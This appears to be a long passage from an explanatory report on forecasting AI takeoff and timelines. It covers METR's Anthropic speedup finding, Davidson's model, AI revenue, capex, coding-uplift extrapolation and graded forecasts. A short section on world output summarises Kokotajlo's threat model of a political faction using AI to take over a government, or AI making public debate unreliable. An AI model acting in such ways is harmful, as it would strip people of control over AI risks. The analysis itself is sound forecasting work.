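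According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the total includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Nesov replied that "most" allows for the possibility that the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more. But if training runs have grown less than outsiders thought, scale-dependent algorithms probably explain less of the recent progress, and Davidson's correction to *r* would be smaller.

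The figures cover the training of models that Anthropic released, not the experiments that led to them, so they don't show that research needs little compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figures also don't fully match the LessWrong post's example of a company that makes up for scarce compute with talent. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but Anthropic can't see their data, and its total spending on compute is growing faster than OpenAI's.

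Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accounts for faster growth in experiment compute and puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of 80%. If he is right, Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because the company sped up by adding both research labor and compute.

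Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. To estimate *r* properly, they would also want to know how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

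### Whether good ideas are running out

There is strong evidence that ideas generally get harder to find. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. In AI, any such slowdown was hard to see by the end of 2026. Epoch AI found in April that three of four capability measures had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models. This fits one of the signs in the LessWrong post, because reasoning models gave researchers a new stage of training to improve. Cotra and Denain reported that OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since February. A delayed catch-up may explain that drop.

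But more researchers and more compute can hide growing difficulty. A better test compares the pace of progress with the effort behind it. As Cotra noted, holding a faster pace takes more and more uplift. If measured uplift keeps climbing in 2027 while the pace stays at about two, growing difficulty is cancelling out most of the extra labour. If the pace also climbs, and compute for experiments grows no faster than usual, *r* is more likely to be above 1.

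Some tasks may also resist automation, in which case AI research labour wouldn't grow in proportion to software. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 model in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes this problem, but only if AI speeds up research on both hardware and software. They have no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They think AI's productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed to set one off, though newer systems are probably getting close.

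### What METR's report changes

Davidson had modelled most of this process in 2023, in his report for Open Philanthropy on how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%. He first estimated how much more effective compute AI would need at 100% than at 20%. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. He then worked out how quickly companies would cover that distance:

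- In a simple calculation with human investment alone, effective compute grew about tenfold every two years, so takeoff lasted eight years.
- Modelling the investment more carefully, with extra bottlenecks, lengthened it to about 12 years.
- Adding the help that AI gives to research and to the wider economy shortened it to about 5 years.
- Running the model many times with different assumptions gave a median of about 3 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 10 months, and another tenth took more than 12 years.

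Davidson assumed that enough compute would have produced AGI even with the algorithms of 2020. His model left out data and the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use. One of its inputs now looks too low, because he assumed that software doubled about once a year, while Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold annual gain implies a doubling every four or five months.

In November 2026, Davidson discussed METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

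To assess the second, he divides the feedback loop into three stages. Higher capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), supplies more research labour. More labour adds to total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments. More effort then raises capability again.

He changed his mind most about the first stage. Capability scores had risen by about two years' worth of progress, and he would have expected such a large increase in research labour to require much more. Some of this gain may not recur, because better AI adds labour partly by taking over more of people's research tasks, and it can't do that once it has taken over all of them.

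Davidson changed his mind only slightly about the second. If extra labour were almost useless without faster growth in compute, Anthropic's pace shouldn't have doubled while training compute grew no faster than before. But compute might still limit the speedup to several times today's pace, which he has always found more plausible. The report also couldn't show how fast algorithms would improve if training runs stopped growing. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

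In the earlier version he posted on LessWrong on 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views that he had seen economists endorse. Six days later, he wrote only that it "counts against" the most extreme one. The weaker wording is easier to defend because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute that Anthropic used for experiments.

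Davidson also thought the third stage looked a bit stronger, since some of the speedup in late 2025 seems to have come from AI progress being easier than expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should therefore revise their view of this stage further, because if AI didn't supply the extra effort, the existing effort must have achieved more. In the later version, Davidson added an exception for a company that had also sped up its hiring or its growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli's argument falls under that exception, so someone who accepts the argument has less reason to change their mind about any of the three stages.

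If the returns to total research effort are 1.39 and labour's share of that effort is 0.55, the earlier formula implies that progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of software multiplies research labour by at least about 2.5, instead of the factor of two in the basic model. Davidson's first stage suggests that labour may grow faster than he used to think, but the METR report doesn't contain a figure precise enough to show whether it grows that fast.

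Cotra noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is still unsure whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. In the 12 November version he added that even without one, full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast, and that "we can't handle that".

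## What revenue, investment and economic growth can show

Much of the evidence about AI research comes from inside AI companies, which choose what to publish. Outsiders can track revenue, investment and economic growth more easily, because listed companies have to report what they earn and spend, and governments measure jobs and output. If AI is close to doing most human work, some of these figures should change beforehand, but people with different views of takeoff disagree about which ones and how early.

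### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023 Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, proposed comparing the gradual and fast takeoff views by how much AI earns before it can double world output every year. If takeoff is gradual, general-purpose AI should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. If takeoff is fast, it should be earning less, and Christiano guessed at anything from $10 million, for a system that ten people build in a basement, to $10 trillion.

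That range covers six factors of ten. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff consider each factor equally likely. Every tenfold rise in revenue then eliminates a sixth of their range and makes a gradual takeoff more likely by comparison. For someone who starts at even odds, the arithmetic is:

| AI revenue per year | Share of the fast-takeoff range left | Probability of gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
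| $1 billion | 67% | 60% |
| $100 billion | 33% | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 86% |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion two or three years later, but it grew faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion a year by August. By Christiano's arithmetic, the odds of a gradual takeoff should have tripled.

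One researcher who expected a fast takeoff rejected this arithmetic. The researcher thought that language models would level off as assistants to people, and that AGI would need a kind of AI that didn't exist yet. If so, expecting a fast takeoff implied nothing about language models' revenue. The researcher also considered it obvious in advance that AI could earn more than $1 billion, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry.

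Christiano replied that the belief does imply a ceiling. If weaker AI transforms the economy first, takeoff is gradual by definition, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect revenue to level off before AI has that effect. He asked why AI that could earn $1 trillion couldn't earn $10 trillion. The researcher agreed that AI would have to change fundamentally before it could match the Industrial Revolution, but thought language models might still matter as much as the internet.

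High AI revenue is evidence against a fast takeoff only if people who expect one predicted that revenue would stop growing at a lower level. The first $100 billion doesn't count against the view of someone who always expected a plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Christiano accepted that low revenue isn't evidence for a fast takeoff either, because people on both sides expect low revenue until late in the process.

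Low AI prices could also make revenue a misleading measure. Human workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year. If AI did all of that work and competition pushed its price down to a tenth of the wages it replaced, AI companies would earn only $5 trillion. Christiano suggested that the cost of running AI might be a more reliable measure than revenue, which depends on accounting choices such as whether a company sells its AI or uses it internally.

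### Why world output may give no warning

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that world output is a poor indicator of both timelines and takeoff speed. He cared most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but the two might depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow from those abilities.

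A political faction could find it worth paying a million dollars a day to run an AI long before AI was cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. Speeding up the whole economy could take years, because it requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Taking over a government might take less time. A country could also keep its best AI secret, or AI could make public debate so unreliable that people could no longer deal with the risks.

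Kokotajlo pointed out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Someone watching output alone would have noticed the shift in power a century and a half too late. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy, and he claimed only that the point of no return could easily come before growth accelerates, not that it probably would.

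Economic growth can make takeoff look faster or slower than it is. If new products take years to spread, growth might jump from 3% to 300% a year even though AI had improved gradually. If a company suddenly built an AGI that cost $10,000 per hour of thought, growth might rise only gradually as the price fell.

This is a good argument against waiting for growth figures, but it applies less to AI companies' revenue, which responds sooner. It also matters less to someone forecasting AGI in Newman's sense, which couldn't arrive without changing the economy. For now, output figures could hardly show anything, because the two companies' revenue is about a thousandth of world output.

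### What AI companies earned in 2026

AI companies usually describe their revenue as a run rate, which scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. Anthropic's earlier announcements put its run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May (collected in Willison, 2026).

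| Date (2026) | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of July to mid-August | $65 billion | $40 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | |
| End of November | | about $50 billion |

The summer figures come from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The two columns aren't fully comparable because when customers buy AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

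Anthropic's reported revenue, which is not scaled up, shows the same slowdown. It was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Anthropic warned investors that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

One company's revenue can stall while its AI is still improving, because sales also depend on its rivals and on what customers want. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters and then flattened. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that November's figure was about 20% below OpenAI's expectations,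 and partly blames the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only in mid-November, so it can't explain the flat revenue in October. During those flat months, OpenAI's AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

Adding the companies together removes the effect of customers switching between them. If OpenAI's run rate was still around $50 billion at the end of October, their combined run rate was about $131 billion. It had grown at a rate of roughly 2.4 times a year since August, compared with the 7.5 times that You and Bye calculated for the first part of 2026.

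Christiano's test would remain undecided at either rate if AGI came very soon. By the end of 2027, combined revenue would be about $0.4 trillion at the slower rate and $1.4 trillion at the faster one, both far below tens of trillions. Someone who expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in 2027 can accept that AI revenue is growing at a record pace and still expect a fast takeoff, because weaker AI wouldn't have had time to earn more.

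### Extrapolating to the whole economy

In July Wiblin, presenting the evidence for 80,000 Hours, noted that Anthropic's recent growth would make its revenue as large as world output by early 2028. He called this a naive extrapolation. Repeating it with later figures, and taking world output to be about $110 trillion, shows how naive:

| Period used | Growth per year at that rate | Revenue equals world output in |
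|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 85 times | early 2028 |
| October 2026 | about 5 times | mid-2031 |
| August to October 2026 | 2.4 times | early 2035 |

A few months of data can move the date by seven years because the calculation compounds any temporary burst of sales. The burst in early 2026 probably happened because coding agents had become reliable enough for programmers to hand over whole projects, and many customers arrived at once. You and Bye compare it to the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in one year and only threefold in the next. Further jumps would depend on AI becoming useful for something else, such as most office work.

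The extrapolation is also circular. Only AI that did an enormous share of the world's work could earn as much as the world economy produces, so extending the line that far already assumes something like AGI. You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of the world economy in about six years. They use this to show that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy, and they don't consider six years of tripling a reasonable forecast.

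Shorter extrapolations have been more accurate. Epoch AI fitted revenue growth of about 10 times a year for Anthropic and 3.4 times for OpenAI, and projected that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. Anthropic had done so by May, at least by the companies' own ways of counting revenue.

### Spending on chips and data centres

Data-centre spending has clearly continued to grow geometrically, which was one of Newman's indicators. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year and more in 2027. Some of this has little to do with AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's spending was outside its cloud business.

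Investment shows what companies expect AI to earn, so it is weaker evidence than revenue. Ehsan notes that some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own large stakes in Anthropic, which spends heavily on their computing services. The four companies can't keep investing at this pace from their own income. The cash they had left after investment fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Wiblin estimated that data centres built at $600 billion a year would have to bring in about that much revenue every year to give investors a good return, several times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

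Chip rents help show whether customers want the capacity. The rent for an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, though the chip should lose value as better ones appear. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the rent rose another 22% in the month to 7 September, to $3.28 an hour. The trend was less clear by mid-October, for which EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual transactions and $3.53 for advertised prices. High rents suggest that demand for AI has outgrown the supply of chips, but they can't show whether this is because AI has become much more useful or because chip factories have fallen behind.

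Computing capacity has grown quickly, but more slowly than revenue did in early 2026. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Newer chips run agents especially well, so total capacity for agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

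When revenue grows faster than capacity, companies are earning more from each unit of computing power. They can do this for a while by raising prices, running models more efficiently or giving customers a larger share of the chips. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, but it can't exceed 100%. If revenue kept growing several times faster than capacity for years, the most likely explanation would be AI doing much more valuable work.

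### Forecasting from revenue

The AI Futures Project uses revenue more carefully. In August 2026 it added a method to its model that links the leading AI company's revenue to capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), instead of to the calendar. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If it was *R*₀ at the start and the index has since risen by *E* points, the formula is:

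*R* = *R*₀ × 10^(*E*/15)

The forecasters guess the leading company's revenue when it has just built an Automated Coder (AC), an AI it would choose over its human software engineers. They use the formula to find the matching ECI score, then estimate when AI will reach it. If data centres grow more slowly, or AI speeds up research, the capability forecast changes, and so does the revenue forecast that depends on it.

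The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used median growth rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

Past data can't show what level of revenue corresponds to AC. The milestone concerns how a company writes its own software, whereas customers pay for many uses of AI, including legal research and help with homework. A company could build an AC but have low revenue because it used most of its chips for research. Another could earn a trillion dollars from AI that still needed human engineers.

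Rapid growth makes this guess matter less. If one forecaster expects AC when revenue reaches $650 billion and another expects it at $6.5 trillion, their dates are only 15 months apart if revenue grows sixfold a year. At the August to October rate of 2.4-fold a year, they are more than two and a half years apart.

Those three months also provided some evidence against the formula. Under the formula, Anthropic's revenue growth from $65 billion to $81 billion corresponds to a gain of only 1.4 ECI points, when the usual trend would have added almost four. Yet METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. The forecasters had warned that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Anthropic was short of computing power and paid a premium for short-term supplies, which may have held back sales. One quarter isn't enough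 to reject the formula, but it is a reason to give it less weight than more direct measures of coding, as the forecasters do.

### Adoption and jobs

Revenue alone can't show how people use AI. Newman's adoption indicators cover this: long tasks, open-ended agents and use beyond enthusiasts.

The evidence is strongest for long tasks. Wiblin reports that from December 2025 programmers were publishing games and apps that Claude had built by working independently for 10 or 20 hours from a single short prompt. Open-ended agents have made less progress outside software, as the AI-run café and shop showed.

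Use has spread. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, and an agent for general computer work reached millions of people. But these numbers don't show whether AI fits into an ordinary job much as a new employee would, which Newman's indicator requires. A large firm could spend $100,000 on AI for its programmers alone.

Slow adoption is harder to interpret because, as Newman warned, regulation or habit may be the cause rather than weak AI. New firms can help separate these causes because they have no old habits. If they hire as many people as established competitors for the same work, habit isn't the main obstacle.

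AI companies are an even better test. Their researchers know the technology well, get new models first and need no licence to use them. Yet even at Anthropic, AI did almost none of the research largely by itself in March 2026. That share then rose quickly over the summer. Regulation and habit probably had little to do with the low starting share, and the quick rise suggests that AI was becoming more capable.

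Fast adoption can also be misleading. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many potential customers haven't caught up with what AI can already do. Adoption figures for 2027 will therefore partly reflect the models of 2026.

Employment is an even slower indicator, and the 2026 studies disagree. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring,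 according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Young people in Canada were also finding fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

Even the same decline in all three countries would do little to distinguish the views. AI that handles only well-defined tasks could replace many junior workers without being close to AGI. In a fast takeoff that starts with automated AI research, most people might keep their jobs until very late. Job losses among experienced staff, which Ruthenis chose as the test of his own view, would be more informative than a fall in entry-level hiring.

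## Turning an indicator into a date and a probability

Nobody can read an arrival date straight off an indicator. Every extrapolation needs three choices, and people who accept the same data can disagree about each of them:

- the indicator's value today
- the shape of its trend, such as whether it doubles at a fixed rate or faster and faster
- the value that counts as arrival

The revenue level that counts as arrival is mostly a guess about what the leading company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder (AC). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method with a clearer endpoint but a less certain starting point.

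### Extrapolating coding uplift

The method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only the speedup AI adds.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when AC arrives. Uplift would then be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty. It would reach 20 after 21 months, in May 2028. The general formula is

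*T* = *d* × log₂((*V* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

where *T* is the wait, *d* is the doubling time, *U* is uplift today and *V* is uplift at arrival. In Kokotajlo's case the part that AI adds has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. Other inputs give other dates (the eight-month column is an invented slow case):

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
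|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

All three starting values have some support. METR's late-2025 experiment with programmers gave figures of about 1.04 and 1.2, Anthropic's staff reported 4 in April, and Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because the people who gained most from AI tended not to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay AC to about April 2030.

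The arrival value matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 would delay AC by only three and a half months. The group's full model, which calculates the uplift at AC instead of assuming it, has a median of 32. The forecasters chose 20 for the simple version because the full model ignores the possibility that AI will do coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

The doubling time comes from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. AI's contribution, which is the uplift above 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the forecasters asked when a model that good would have appeared if Anthropic had stayed on that trend. This adjustment lengthens the gap from seven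 months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift. Lifland and colleagues argue that this shouldn't distort the estimated growth rate unless the overestimate has been growing. That is broadly right, but the early figure is so close to 1 that a small error in it has a large effect. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5, the corrected doubling time is 4.8 months instead of 3.5. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable, because the early figure is the median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean.

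A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection. AI might produce nothing without a human programmer, however much it speeds one up, so the reader thought evidence of AI working independently should count for far more than any speedup. Amdahl's law partly answers this. If AI does some coding tasks instantly and gives no help with the rest, an uplift of 20 means the rest used to take only 5% of engineers' time. But the company still needs engineers for that 5%. The AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that some important coding tasks will always be beyond AI, and assumes in its full model that AI eventually does all of them. The uplift trend can't confirm this assumption, so it is useful to check separately whether AI finishes whole projects unaided.

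### Why the forecasters moved away from time horizons

The group's original model used METR's time horizons to decide when AI would count as an AC. Lifland and colleagues came to see serious weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend in time horizons will accelerate.

Kokotajlo's own revisions show how uncertain the arrival value was. He had thought that an AC would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years. In the AI Futures Project's April update he cut this to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change in judgement brings AC forward by about six months. A figure of ten years instead of one would put AC 13 months later.

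The shape of the trend matters more for time horizons than for uplift because time horizons need more doublings. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If a time horizon needs ten doublings and the first takes four months, all ten take 26 months, compared with 40 at a constant doubling time. Uplift needs only 4.2 doublings, so if the first takes five months, the same acceleration shortens the wait from 21 months to 18.

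The forecasters give uplift the most weight, though they accept that time horizons are easier to measure. Nobody has measured uplift well at the companies that matter, and an error in estimating its current value can move the predicted date by a year.

They also kept the older method and the revenue method, and all three gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

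Agreement between the three methods is some reason to trust their dates, but less than three separate confirmations would be. All three use the same model to predict how fast AI will improve, so an error in that model would shift every date in the same direction. The same people also chose the inputs for each method. They admit in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

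Averaging the three methods reduces the error much less if their errors are correlated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each method is typically wrong by 12 months. If the errors are unrelated, the average is typically wrong by about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is typically wrong by about 11 months.

### From one date to a probability

A single date doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are, so a forecaster can give each input a range, calculate the date for many combinations and find the share that fall before a given year. If all nine dates in the uplift table were equally likely, AC would have a 33% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 67% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of May 2028. The full AI Futures Model does much the same with many more inputs and runs. It also lets uplift double faster as AI takes over more coding tasks.

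The forecasters then adjust the results for whatever they think the model leaves out. In August this gave them:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their early dates are only months apart but their late ones differ by forty years, so most of their disagreement is about how long AC might take if the model is wrong. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar allowance in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly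 stronger milestone and he chose 2030 instead. He now thinks 2030 was the better forecast.

A timelines model is useful even if judgement can move its result by years, because it makes forecasters write down their assumptions, so that others can find the one they disagree with. A critic known as titotal, who had examined the model behind *AI 2027*, advised people to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that a model and vibes together are better than vibes alone. These positions are compatible, because a model can be useful without its dates being precise enough to build an inflexible plan around.

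### How far a new report should move a forecast

Extrapolation gives a starting probability. When new evidence arrives, the question is how much likelier that evidence was if AGI is near than if it is far away. The answer is called the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on the fast path / chance of the evidence on the slow path)

Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that the world is on a fast path, or odds of 3 to 7. A report then comes out that had a 50% chance of appearing on the fast path and a 5% chance on the slow one. The report was 10 times as likely on the fast path, so the reader multiplies the odds by 10 to get 30 to 7, or 81%. If the report had a 25% chance of appearing on the slow path instead, it would be only twice as likely on the fast path, and the odds would become 6 to 7, or 46%.

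Much of the argument about METR's report on Anthropic can be put in these terms. Tadepalli accepts that the company sped up, but he thinks extra computing power for experiments explains much of the speedup. A company could buy that on a slow path as well, so for him the ratio is closer to 2 than to 10. The result also depends on the reader's starting probability. Someone who began at 5% would be at only 34% after a report with a ratio of 10.

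Multiplying ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the report has a ratio of 2, and two commentators write articles that simply accept it. A reader who counts all three as separate evidence, each with a ratio of 2, multiplies the odds by eight and ends up at 77%. But once the report is out, the articles are about equally likely on either path, so the reader should stay at 46%.

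Related evidence can still change the estimate. Suppose the same company's staff then report large speedups. The size of the update depends on how likely those reports were on each path, given that the company's models are already known to be improving faster. If they were 60% likely on the fast path and 40% likely on the slow one, the ratio is 1.5, which raises the reader's probability of the fast path from 46% to 56%.

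The risk of double counting was high in November 2026, because someone who read the following three sources had mostly read about one measurement at one company. Cotra's estimate of how fast Anthropic's researchers must be working and the AI Futures Project's new forecast both started from METR's figure. The forecasting site Metaculus listed that forecast among the key factors for its own AGI question.

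### How the forecasts have done

The most thoroughly graded forecast is *AI 2027*. For each quantity in the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast it had really changed with how fast the scenario said it would, so that a pace of 100% means exactly on schedule. In February 2026 the average was about 65%, but the separate results differed widely:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
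|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue run rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 104% of the pace that the group's 2025 model should have given. But the graph the group published contained an error, and the pace was 66% of what that graph showed.

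The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. More data had come in, but the group had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these, SWE-bench, had been well behind schedule, so dropping it would have raised the grade.

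The group can turn a pace into a date. The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches full automation of coding 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months, until about August 2027. At 90% the date is March 2027, and at 60% it is March 2028. Kokotajlo treated this as another sign that his forecast was about right and moved his AC median one month earlier because of it. But the grade adds little independent support, because it includes revenue, time horizons and uplift, which are also the inputs to the other three methods.

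A grade below 100% also doesn't mean that progress was slower than the scenario's authors expected. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from when the scenario was published, says that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the rest of the team had later medians. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile outcome for speed. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore close to what several of them expected.

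The choice of measure can still change how accurate a forecast looks. *AI 2027* was too cautious about revenue. Todd points out that it had the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. But its forecast of the length of task that AI can do looks far too optimistic when compared with results on the companies' own work. Naam calculates that its curve was 111 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 114 times Google's. The curve was a forecast of METR's measure, so the gap partly reflects the difference between METR's tasks and real work, but anyone who took it as a forecast of real work would have been badly misled.

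The group's own forecasts for AC moved earlier through most of 2026:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The largest miss came next, when METR's report implied the 1.7-times speedup that the August model had given less than a 4% chance. In December 2025 the group had released a model that predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model, in significant part because the new one assumed smaller speedups from AI before that point. METR's finding was evidence against that assumption.

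After the miss, Lifland and colleagues estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to the speedup | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | late 2027 |
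| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The method in the last row uses likelihoods directly. The forecasters ran the model many times with different inputs, kept only the runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November, and looked at when SAR arrived in those runs. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates were later, because this ruled out runs in which AI was improving even faster.

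The procedure has a weakness when the evidence was as unlikely under the model as it was here. If fewer than 4% of runs match, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 remain, and those have unusual combinations of inputs. One of those combinations may be correct, or the model itself may be wrong, in which case the remaining runs may be no better a guide than the discarded ones. The forecasters looked for the mistake but couldn't reach strong conclusions about what it was. They still forecast SAR in 2027, relying on the simple extrapolations as well as the filtered model. These all use information from Anthropic, so their rough agreement has the same limits as the agreement among the August methods.

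Other forecasters have made mistakes that are easier to identify. Todd expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the recent faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, on a difficult benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

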